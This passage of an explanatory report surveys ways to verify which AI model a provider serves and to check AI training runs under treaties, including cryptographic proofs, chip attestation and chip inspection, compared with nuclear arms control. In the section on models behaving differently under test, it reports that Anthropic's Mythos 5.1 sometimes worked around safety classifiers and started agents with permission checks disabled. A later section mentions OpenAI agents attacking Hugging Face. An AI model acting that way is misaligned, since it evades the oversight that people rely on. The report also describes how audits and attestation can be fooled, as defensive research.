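*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which tests 16 models from 10 families, emphasises the large contrast between 4 and 53 percent. The flags are less convincing, because the audit missed 22 percent of the cases in which another model wrote every reply and flagged a change in reasoning effort almost as often as a change of model. Whether flagging a change in effort is a false alarm depends on the claim being checked. An auditor who cares only about the weights would call it one, but an auditor who tested the model at high effort would want to know about the change. The paper counts a flag as a false positive only when the service runs the claimed model in the reference configuration.

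For a closed model, the trusted replies usually come from the company's own service, so the comparison can expose a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest company. An auditor could avoid this problem by saving replies during the audit and using them later as a template. She would have to keep her prompts secret, because a provider that recognised them could send them to the audited model and everything else to a cheaper one.

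### Repeating the calculation

Someone who has the weights can run the same prompt again and compare the results in detail. The comparison is complicated because computers don't always give the same answer: the order in which they add numbers affects rounding. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server changes the order of its additions depending on how many requests it is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with no intended randomness, produced 80 different replies.

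*TOPLOC* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing numbers from inside the model. The provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers in the model's last hidden layer and sends them in compressed form, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (words or parts of words). The checker runs the text through its own copy of the model and looks for approximately the same numbers. The paper reports that the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its tests, with no false positives.

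*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC while training a model partly on computers its organisers did not control. Checking text was up to 100 times faster than generating it, because a model can process a finished text all at once but must write it one token at a time. The project could reduce the computation further by checking random batches and penalising invalid ones. As with preloaded detectors, the provider cannot cheat without risking detection if it doesn't know which item the checker will choose.

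Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small deviations such as quantization. This conflicts with the TOPLOC paper's perfect score, unless that score reflects larger changes in precision. They also object that the numbers are evidence that the text is consistent with the model, but not that the model wrote it. Even with a better threshold, a provider could take a text from anywhere, run it through the audited model, and send the resulting numbers.

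Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of each token. The model gives every possible next token t a score ℓ(t), called a logit. The software adds a random number g(t), scaled by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

s(t) = ℓ(t) + T·g(t)

If the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, they get the same g(t) and should nearly always pick the same token. In the experiments, they agreed on more than 98 percent of tokens. When they disagree, the auditor calculates how far the provider's token scores below her own. Suppose her top token scores 7.31. If the provider's token scores 7.30 by her calculation, rounding could explain the difference, but a score of 4.20 would be very hard to explain that way.

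She averages these shortfalls over many tokens. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the original with an AUC above 0.999, meaning a random batch from the quantized model scored worse than a random honest batch more than 99.9 percent of the time. A variant that compares compressed internal numbers needed only two tokens, but it doesn't check how the provider chose the words.

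The auditor still has to decide how much disagreement is harmless. Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold from runs on trusted machines. When they allowed two types of graphics processor (GPU), the normal variation for one model grew so much that a change of 0.1 in sampling temperature became hard to detect.

Anyone can use the method today on models with published weights. For a closed model, the checker needs the weights, the hidden system prompt and the seed. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that ordinary customers never have these. A trusted third party could hold them. Alternatively, an auditor could repeat the calculations on the company's premises, but would then have to trust the computer used.

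### A signed statement from the chip

An attestation is a chip's signed statement of which software and data it has loaded. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this arrangement for AI servers.

1. The processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine with keys that the operator never has.
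2. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the loaded software and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The GPU supplies a similar report about its own state.
4. A remote customer checks both reports, and the GPU releases the keys for the session only if they are valid.

Encryption protects the weights, prompts and replies in memory and on the links between chips, so a customer can learn which software is running without seeing the weights. If the measured software also checks the weights, system prompt and filters against the commitment made at the audit, the attestation can cover the whole system. This would distinguish Fable from Mythos, provided every relevant filter runs inside the protected environment. The provider also doesn't need to prepare a separate proof for every reply.

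The weakness is that a customer has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes attesting properties of large generative models, assumes that the GPU is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks on it. But in 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems using cheap electronics and physical access to the machine. Someone with such a key could sign a false statement about which software the machine ran. SC Media reports that the stolen keys could also undermine NVIDIA's protection for GPUs, and that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix.

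How serious this is depends on whom the customer suspects. A company that rents a server and fears remote hackers may reasonably ignore an attack that requires physical access to the machine. In an audit, the suspect may own both the machine and the building, which puts the auditor in the same position as a warhead inspector whose instrument is left overnight on the host's premises. Seals, cameras and surprise visits to the data centre would make tampering harder, but they would also bring back the custody problems that digital copies seemed to avoid.

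### Proving the calculation

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the chip. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights and attaches a proof to a reply. Anyone can then check that the committed weights produced the reply, even years later and without seeing the weights.

A check can be much cheaper than the calculation because most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, large tables of numbers. To test whether A·B = C, a checker can choose a random column of numbers r and compare

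A·(B·r) with C·r

For n-by-n matrices, this check takes about 3n² multiplications, while calculating A·B in the usual way takes n³. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/p. Proof systems use a related but more elaborate check, the sumcheck protocol, which works from commitments so that the checker doesn't need the matrices. The provider derives the random numbers by hashing what it has already committed to, so nobody has to question it live. Third parties can therefore check the proof too, unlike the record of an interactive zero-knowledge exchange.

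Solberg's system does arithmetic with remainders modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion. Different numbers can have the same remainder, as 50 and 150 do modulo 100, so a dishonest provider might replace one with the other. A single step in a language model can involve sums of more than a billion, so the system has to prove for every step that the numbers stay below the limit set by the prime. Solberg puts the chance of a false proof passing at 2⁻¹⁰³.

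Early systems were very slow. ZKML translated models into circuits for a general-purpose proof system. zkLLM combined sumcheck for the matrices with tables for the other operations, and its designers reported 803 seconds for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply this way would take 18 days, but that assumes a separate proof for every token, while newer systems prove a whole text at once. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported in *zkGPT* a speedup of about 185 times over ZKML, though Solberg notes that their system was aimed at models the size of GPT-2, tiny by current standards.

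Published times also depend heavily on the equipment. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) ran zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model in 388 seconds, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) needed about 25 minutes for the same number of layers. The second paper reports that recent systems take 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token and are 10 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary use.

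Anthropic published a faster system, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026 and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would be more than 5,000 times faster, although the two systems may have used different hardware.

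| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2026 rerun | Llama-2-7B | 388 s for one pass | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 18.8 MB | 17 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 s |

FlashProve still needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software running the same model, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The comparison is with reading a prompt. Writing a reply takes more time per token, so the ratio to ordinary writing would be lower. To reduce the added GPU time, a provider could prove only a random sample of its replies. If a proof takes 72 times as much GPU time as a reply, proving one reply in 1,000 adds about 7 percent to the total. If 1 percent of replies came from the wrong model, a random sample of 300 would include at least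 one of them 95 percent of the time. The provider would have to commit to all its replies before learning which ones the auditor picked, just as a host must fix its list of warheads before the inspector draws her sample.

FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

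### A proof about a slightly different model

Both systems prove calculations done in whole numbers, while commercial servers use floating-point numbers, rounded at each step. The small differences add up. Solberg reports that the top-ranked token in FlashProve's whole-number model differed from the 16-bit original's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. If disagreements at 6.8 percent of positions were independent, the two models would agree on every token of a 100-token reply less than once in 1,000 times.

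Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports a test that supports this. None of 192 replies from ordinary software matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. An honest provider would therefore fail a strict check if it served its usual model. It could instead accept a looser check, which would also make cheating easier, or serve the whole-number model to its customers.

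Serving the whole-number model would modestly reduce quality. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's version picked the same token as the original 86.3 percent of the time, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3 percent higher. Sable's versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test. The auditor should test the whole-number version too, because safety findings might not carry over as well as test scores, and the proof would otherwise tie each reply to a model that nobody had audited.

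FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens of context, far less than many real conversations, and doesn't cover random sampling. In the main benchmark, each proof checked only one generated token, although Anthropic's researchers found no measurable slowdown when they checked every token in the reply. Solberg points out that if the provider cuts a reply short, it still passes as a shorter reply. Anthropic also warns that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

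Song proposes to leave the provider's normal software unchanged and prove only random samples of its calculations, with an allowance for rounding. If a fraction σ of the calculation is wrong, k samples all miss it with a probability of

(1 − σ)ᵏ

With the threshold σ set to 0.5 and 105 samples, a cheating provider's chance of passing is 2⁻¹⁰⁵ per attempt, so even one that tried 2⁶⁴ times would almost certainly fail. But these settings let a provider skip just under half of the computationally heavy work without penalty. Lowering σ to 0.1 requires 691 samples from each of three pools, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times the resources. In Song's tests on five models, every honest calculation stayed within the rounding allowance. However, the work is a single researcher's preprint, and its main demonstration took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

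*Towards Verifiable AI* takes this approach further by having the provider commit to all the model's internal numbers and then reveal a random path through them. This takes milliseconds, but the guarantee depends on the assumption that numbers from different models can be told apart.

### Instructions, filters and tools

A proof that covers only the weights would not distinguish Fable from Mythos. Song's commitment also covers the hidden system prompt, the sampling rule and the stopping conditions, but not separate models that check or summarise the text. Fable relies on such models, called classifiers, to block dangerous requests. Song suggests giving each of these models its own commitment. The provider would then have to prove that the classifier examined a given request and allowed it, and that the system acted on the result.

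*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extends proofs to agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps with the help of other programs. Proving one run of a coding assistant took about 100 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds. But a proof about the model cannot show that information from an outside tool was true. If a search engine returned a false page, the model could process it exactly as the auditor expected and still give a harmful answer.

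### When a model behaves differently under test

Even if the deployed model exactly matches the audited one, the match shows only that the audit's findings apply to it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results mean much outside the tested settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford University adds that the problem grows as evaluators move from single models to whole systems and groups of agents.

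A model with identical weights can still behave differently after the audit, because its output also depends on its input. If test prompts differ noticeably from real ones, the same model can refuse a dangerous request in a test and comply with a similar one in use. The closer parallel in warhead verification is a hidden circuit in an information barrier that acts only during the real inspection, rather than the warhead itself, whose plutonium emits neutrons whether or not anyone is measuring them.

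Anthropic's monitoring found no case of Mythos 5.1 deliberately underperforming on a test. But the company rates the model among the most capable it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic also found that in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored replies during internal use, the model worked around safety classifiers or started other agents with permission checks turned off. At a rate of 0.01 percent, an auditor would need about 30,000 realistic tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case.

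Confirming the model's identity can still help. If every reply is tied to a commitment, an auditor who learns of an incident can identify the version responsible and rerun the same prompt on it. She can also add real conversations to her tests, where privacy rules allow. These checks would make it harder for a provider to blame an incident on a version that no longer exists, though the model could still have hidden behaviour.

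### Evaluators inside the companies

People with enough access could do part of this work without new cryptography. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. An evaluator with this access could calculate the hash of the weights she tested, read the code that loads weights onto the public servers, and check at times of her choosing whether the deployed weights have the same hash. She could also examine the filters and system prompts, which the cryptographic methods cover poorly.

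Her independence would then be a large part of the evidence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay Accenture for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant commercial ties like these.

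The companies also worry about their secrets. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought strict control in early October over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic later said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact only confidential information. The host of a warhead inspection faces the same dilemma, but here the parties are trying to solve it with contracts. A statement that the hashes matched would reveal almost nothing, so it should be among the easiest findings to publish.

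OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

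The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they don't directly address which model the public is using. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and someone else would have to check any model that OpenAI deploys after that. FlashProve is not yet ready to be used for these checks, since Anthropic has released it as an unmaintained research project and has announced no plans to build it into its commercial services.

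## Verifying AI training runs and undeclared computing

An auditor who confirms which model answers the public learns nothing about other models the company has trained and kept private. An agreement to limit AI development would have to cover training runs, the long computations that set a model's weights. The inspector would need to know that the host, meaning the company or state that controls the computers, had described each declared run accurately and had carried out no undeclared runs.

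### Centrifuges, chips and the nuclear precedent

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) compares AI chips to uranium centrifuges, which can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb. IAEA inspectors check that states use their centrifuges only for peaceful purposes. AI chips can train a useful model or a dangerous one, and an outsider can't easily tell the two runs apart. Inspecting civilian nuclear plants is therefore a closer precedent for verifying training runs than testing warheads is, although an AI inspector would also have to check data that the host keeps secret.

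*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how well nuclear inspections have worked. The strongest system for each type of treaty had no known major failures, but some weaker predecessors did. The IAEA's original safeguards concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed a weapon despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system. Baker concludes that, with preparation, AI verification would be no harder than what arms control has already managed, and that states should start with a limited system they can expand. Inspections may have worked less well than the record suggests, since it can't include violations that nobody discovered.

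Two reports from 2025 turned the comparison into designs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four checks:

- the host has described its declared work accurately;
- that work obeys the rules;
- known data centres do no unreported work;
- there are no hidden data centres.

They propose six layers of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle cover all four checks, so the layers would back each other up. A rational host would cheat wherever the checks were weakest.

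Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are also cautiously optimistic. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. The two teams disagree about methods. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers and interviews as full layers of verification that states could set up quickly, though their reliability is uncertain. Harack and colleagues consider evidence from personnel less suitable as an independent support for an agreement. Harack and colleagues also think that engineers might design and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months, while Baker and colleagues warn that precise monitoring might require making millions of devices, one for every chip.

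They also differ on which sites a treaty must cover. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to split a training run among many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites too. The second assumption is safer for a treaty, but it gives inspectors much more work.

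Later work has examined how far the nuclear comparison holds. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through the IAEA's methods one by one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which experts can check against objective standards, while no comparable method can detect in advance the harm an AI system might do. This is a serious problem for a treaty that bans dangerous models, but it matters less for one that limits computation, because inspectors can count chips and estimate how much work they have done.

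### Checking a declared run

Shavit's proposal has the host commit to a record of the run, which the inspector then tests at random.

1. Software built into each chip pauses at random moments and saves the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory, along with a hash. The host can't predict these moments, so it can't swap in false weights beforehand.
2. The host keeps a transcript of the run, containing the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at intervals. It gives the inspector only the hashes.
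3. The inspector picks chips at random, checks them for tampering, and reads the hashes of their snapshots.
4. The host loads the matching transcript into a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.
5. The cluster repeats randomly chosen segments of the run, tests whether the run obeyed the treaty's rules, and reports only the results.

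To check a segment, the cluster starts from one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data, and compares its result W′ with the host's next checkpoint W:

‖W − W′‖ < ε

The tolerance ε allows for small differences that the hardware introduces. The cluster acts as an information barrier, and Harack and colleagues propose a similar neutral data centre.

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the host has falsified 100 of them. Repeating 29 random segments would have a 95 percent chance of exposing the fraud, using 2.9 percent of the original computation. But a host could instead join the records of two runs and present them as one. Only the segment at the join would be false, and repeating 29 random segments would have a 2.9 percent chance of finding it.

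Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights or checking that the model performs better on data it was just trained on. The treaty could also require every run to start from weights generated by an agreed random procedure, and the host to commit to the order of its data in advance. Limited experiments support some of these defences, but nobody has proved that a clever forger couldn't get past them.

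Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, is particularly hard to verify. The model produces much of its training data during the run, so the host can't commit to the data beforehand. This gap is important because companies use reinforcement learning in training their most advanced models. OpenAI paused such training after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

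A cryptographic proof of training would remove the need to repeat the work on a trusted cluster. Shavit judged in 2023 that the available methods were too inefficient for the largest models. Proofs for finished models have since become much faster. But if proofs of training had FlashProve's 72-fold overhead, a three-month run would take 18 years to prove on the same chips. Proving a random 1 percent of the steps would add 72 percent to the run's computation, while repeating them on a trusted cluster would add about 1 percent.

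### How many chips to inspect

The inspector needs to find only one chip with a snapshot from a forbidden run. Suppose a treaty bans runs of more than 9.9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and a host with 100,000 chips secretly carries out a run twice that size. Snapshots from the first half don't prove a violation, because the host could have stopped at the limit. If the second half lasts a year and each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ per day, the second half requires about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips working all year.

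If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95 percent chance of saving at least one in a 30-day inspection period. A randomly chosen chip is therefore incriminating with a probability of

q = (314 / 100,000) × 0.95 ≈ 0.003

For a 90 percent chance of finding at least one such chip during the year, the inspector needs

n = ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 771

inspections, or about 63 every 30 days. This matches the figure in Shavit's table. Any single period has only a 17 percent chance of exposing the run, so the inspector would probably not find it early on. Assuming that chips work at full capacity favours the host. At 40 percent of capacity it would need 785 chips, which would be easier to find.

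Shavit also estimates how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. With ten million chips, each three times as powerful, inspectors would need to sample about 232,000 chips a year to detect a run of roughly this size. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The calculation depends on a complete list of chips and accurate records from every chip on it. Companies also use these chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to detect on the chip whether it is training a model. Some chips would therefore be exempt at first. If the host could exempt 1 percent of its chips, it would have 1,000 exempt chips, three times as many as the forbidden run needs.

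### Accounting for the work of known chips

Compute accounting is meant to catch unreported work on declared chips. The inspector estimates how much computation a data centre has done and checks that the declared jobs account for about that much. Power meters can help because hidden work uses electricity and makes the declared jobs look unnecessarily slow.

The estimate is hard to make precise. Baker and colleagues report that AI chips may use from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of their capacity, depending on the job, and no simple formula converts power use into a number of operations. If the inspector's total for 100,000 busy chips is uncertain by 5 percent, the host could hide the work of 5,000 chips. Plutonium accounting has the same problem when a small percentage error applies to a large stock.

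A host can also inflate its declarations to cover the hidden work. It might report the same job twice or submit a program with useless calculations that it never ran. Inspectors can search for duplicates, but Baker and colleagues expect useless calculations to be harder to detect.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method in which the inspector records a hash and the time of all data entering or leaving the data centre. The host must later show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. The inspector doesn't have to trust the host's processors, so the method avoids the weaknesses of chip attestation. She still has to be sure that no cable bypasses the recorder, and the method doesn't address data centres that she doesn't know about.

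### Chips that nobody declared

Hidden chips pose the same problem as undeclared warheads. If the 314 chips in the example were in an unlisted building, none of the 771 inspections would find them. But working chips leave more traces than a stored warhead.

| Trace | Stored warhead | Working AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Needs almost none | Need electricity and cooling throughout the run |
| Supply chain | May contain material made decades ago under poor records | Come from a small number of advanced factories |
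| Site | Can look like a conventional weapon in a guarded depot | Large data centres are conspicuous, small ones much less so |
| Personnel | Needs guards and occasional maintenance | Hundreds of people may work on one large model |

Power use is a good clue only to large sites. If each chip and its cooling used one kilowatt, 100,000 chips would need 100 megawatts, but 314 chips would need about 0.3 megawatts, which an ordinary factory could conceal. Satellites can photograph buildings and measure their heat, but a host could put chips underground or divide them among several sites.

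*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers data centers on the seabed and how inspectors might detect them by heat, sound or images. It is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a leading model. Baker and colleagues add that the host might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such projects, and that the company's employees could report the work.

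The chip supply chain is probably the best place to start verification. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the size Shavit considers necessary for efficient training. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory, record each owner in an international register, and check a random sample each year. Chips sold before the register began would be harder to trace. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that the American chip designer NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023. Failing to trace just 1 percent of those would leave nearly 40,000 unaccounted for.

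Whistleblowers are another source of evidence. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one would report it. For a team of 30, the figure would be 26 percent, and a host would choose its most loyal staff. Baker and colleagues also expect that AI systems may take over more of the work, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

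The comparison with warheads no longer holds once training is complete. A hidden warhead is still a single object when found, but a host can copy a model's weights without leaving a trace. Shavit notes that the copies can run on consumer GPUs, which his scheme doesn't monitor. The host therefore only has to hide its chips until the run ends. Deferred verification of warheads can leave the search for hidden material until last, but an AI treaty can't wait that long. Shavit suggests setting the inspectors' threshold at a fraction of the legal limit, so that they might find a run before it finishes. This would require more inspections, because a smaller run uses fewer chips.

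The threshold would also need revising, because as chips get faster and training methods improve, a host needs fewer chips to build a model with the same abilities. Baker and colleagues therefore see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while governments prepare defences. They don't expect it to keep any particular ability out of reach forever.

### The demand for verification in 2026

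Calls for such tools grew in 2026 as people inside the industry began asking for limits. In the summer, employees of AI companies published an open letter urging governments to "pace" the most advanced development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on companies to slow down until safety research caught up, and Altman and Elon Musk joined him the same day. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that competitors who agree to slow down may be challenged under American antitrust law.

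Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the drawbacks, but they recommend developing verification technology now so that governments have the option of pacing later. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that this technology would let the US and China slow down without trusting each other. Amodo has a commercial interest in this argument because it is developing a system that repeats parts of a declared computation. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) points out that neither Amodo's system nor a chip-based one from Lucid Computing can detect training in a hidden data centre.

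The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September did not create a verification system. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the companies state only that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt certain controls and audits, and nothing in the text compels them to do so. Even a binding version would cover only American companies, so Washington could not use it to learn what was happening in Chinese data centres.

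The United States and China have also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes a modest treaty that such talks might aim for, in which each country would declare its large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. The treaty would give both countries warning of each other's runs without requiring either to stop. It would appeal to them only if neither expected a temporary lead to become permanent.

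In 1963, according to a War on the Rocks article, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The article forecasts a similar dispute over AI, because each additional check may expose secrets, and better AI tools would let inspectors infer more from the same data. Designers of warhead inspections face a version of this problem when they decide how many views of a warhead to allow.

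Distrust of the equipment could also be an obstacle. Free Times reports that China is sceptical of Western verification technology, and cites a 2025 dispute over NVIDIA after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. A rival can more easily accept a chip that reports its location if nobody abroad can switch it off. Baker and colleagues advise caution with devices that both verify and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

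Governments can do some of the groundwork for verification at home. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a game-theory model to argue that a state can't prove its compliance to a rival without knowing what its own AI industry is doing. It recommends registers of computing equipment, licences, audits and incident reports. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks the Congress elected in November 2026 probably has majorities in both parties for stronger export controls and action against chip smuggling, and perhaps enough support for whistleblower protections. These measures would help inspectors trace chips and hear from staff, but Trump opposes binding AI regulation and could veto a broader law.

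In RAND's model, verification deters cheating less as rivals come to believe that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) is close. A state that expects to build it within months has little reason to fear a punishment that would take years to have an effect.
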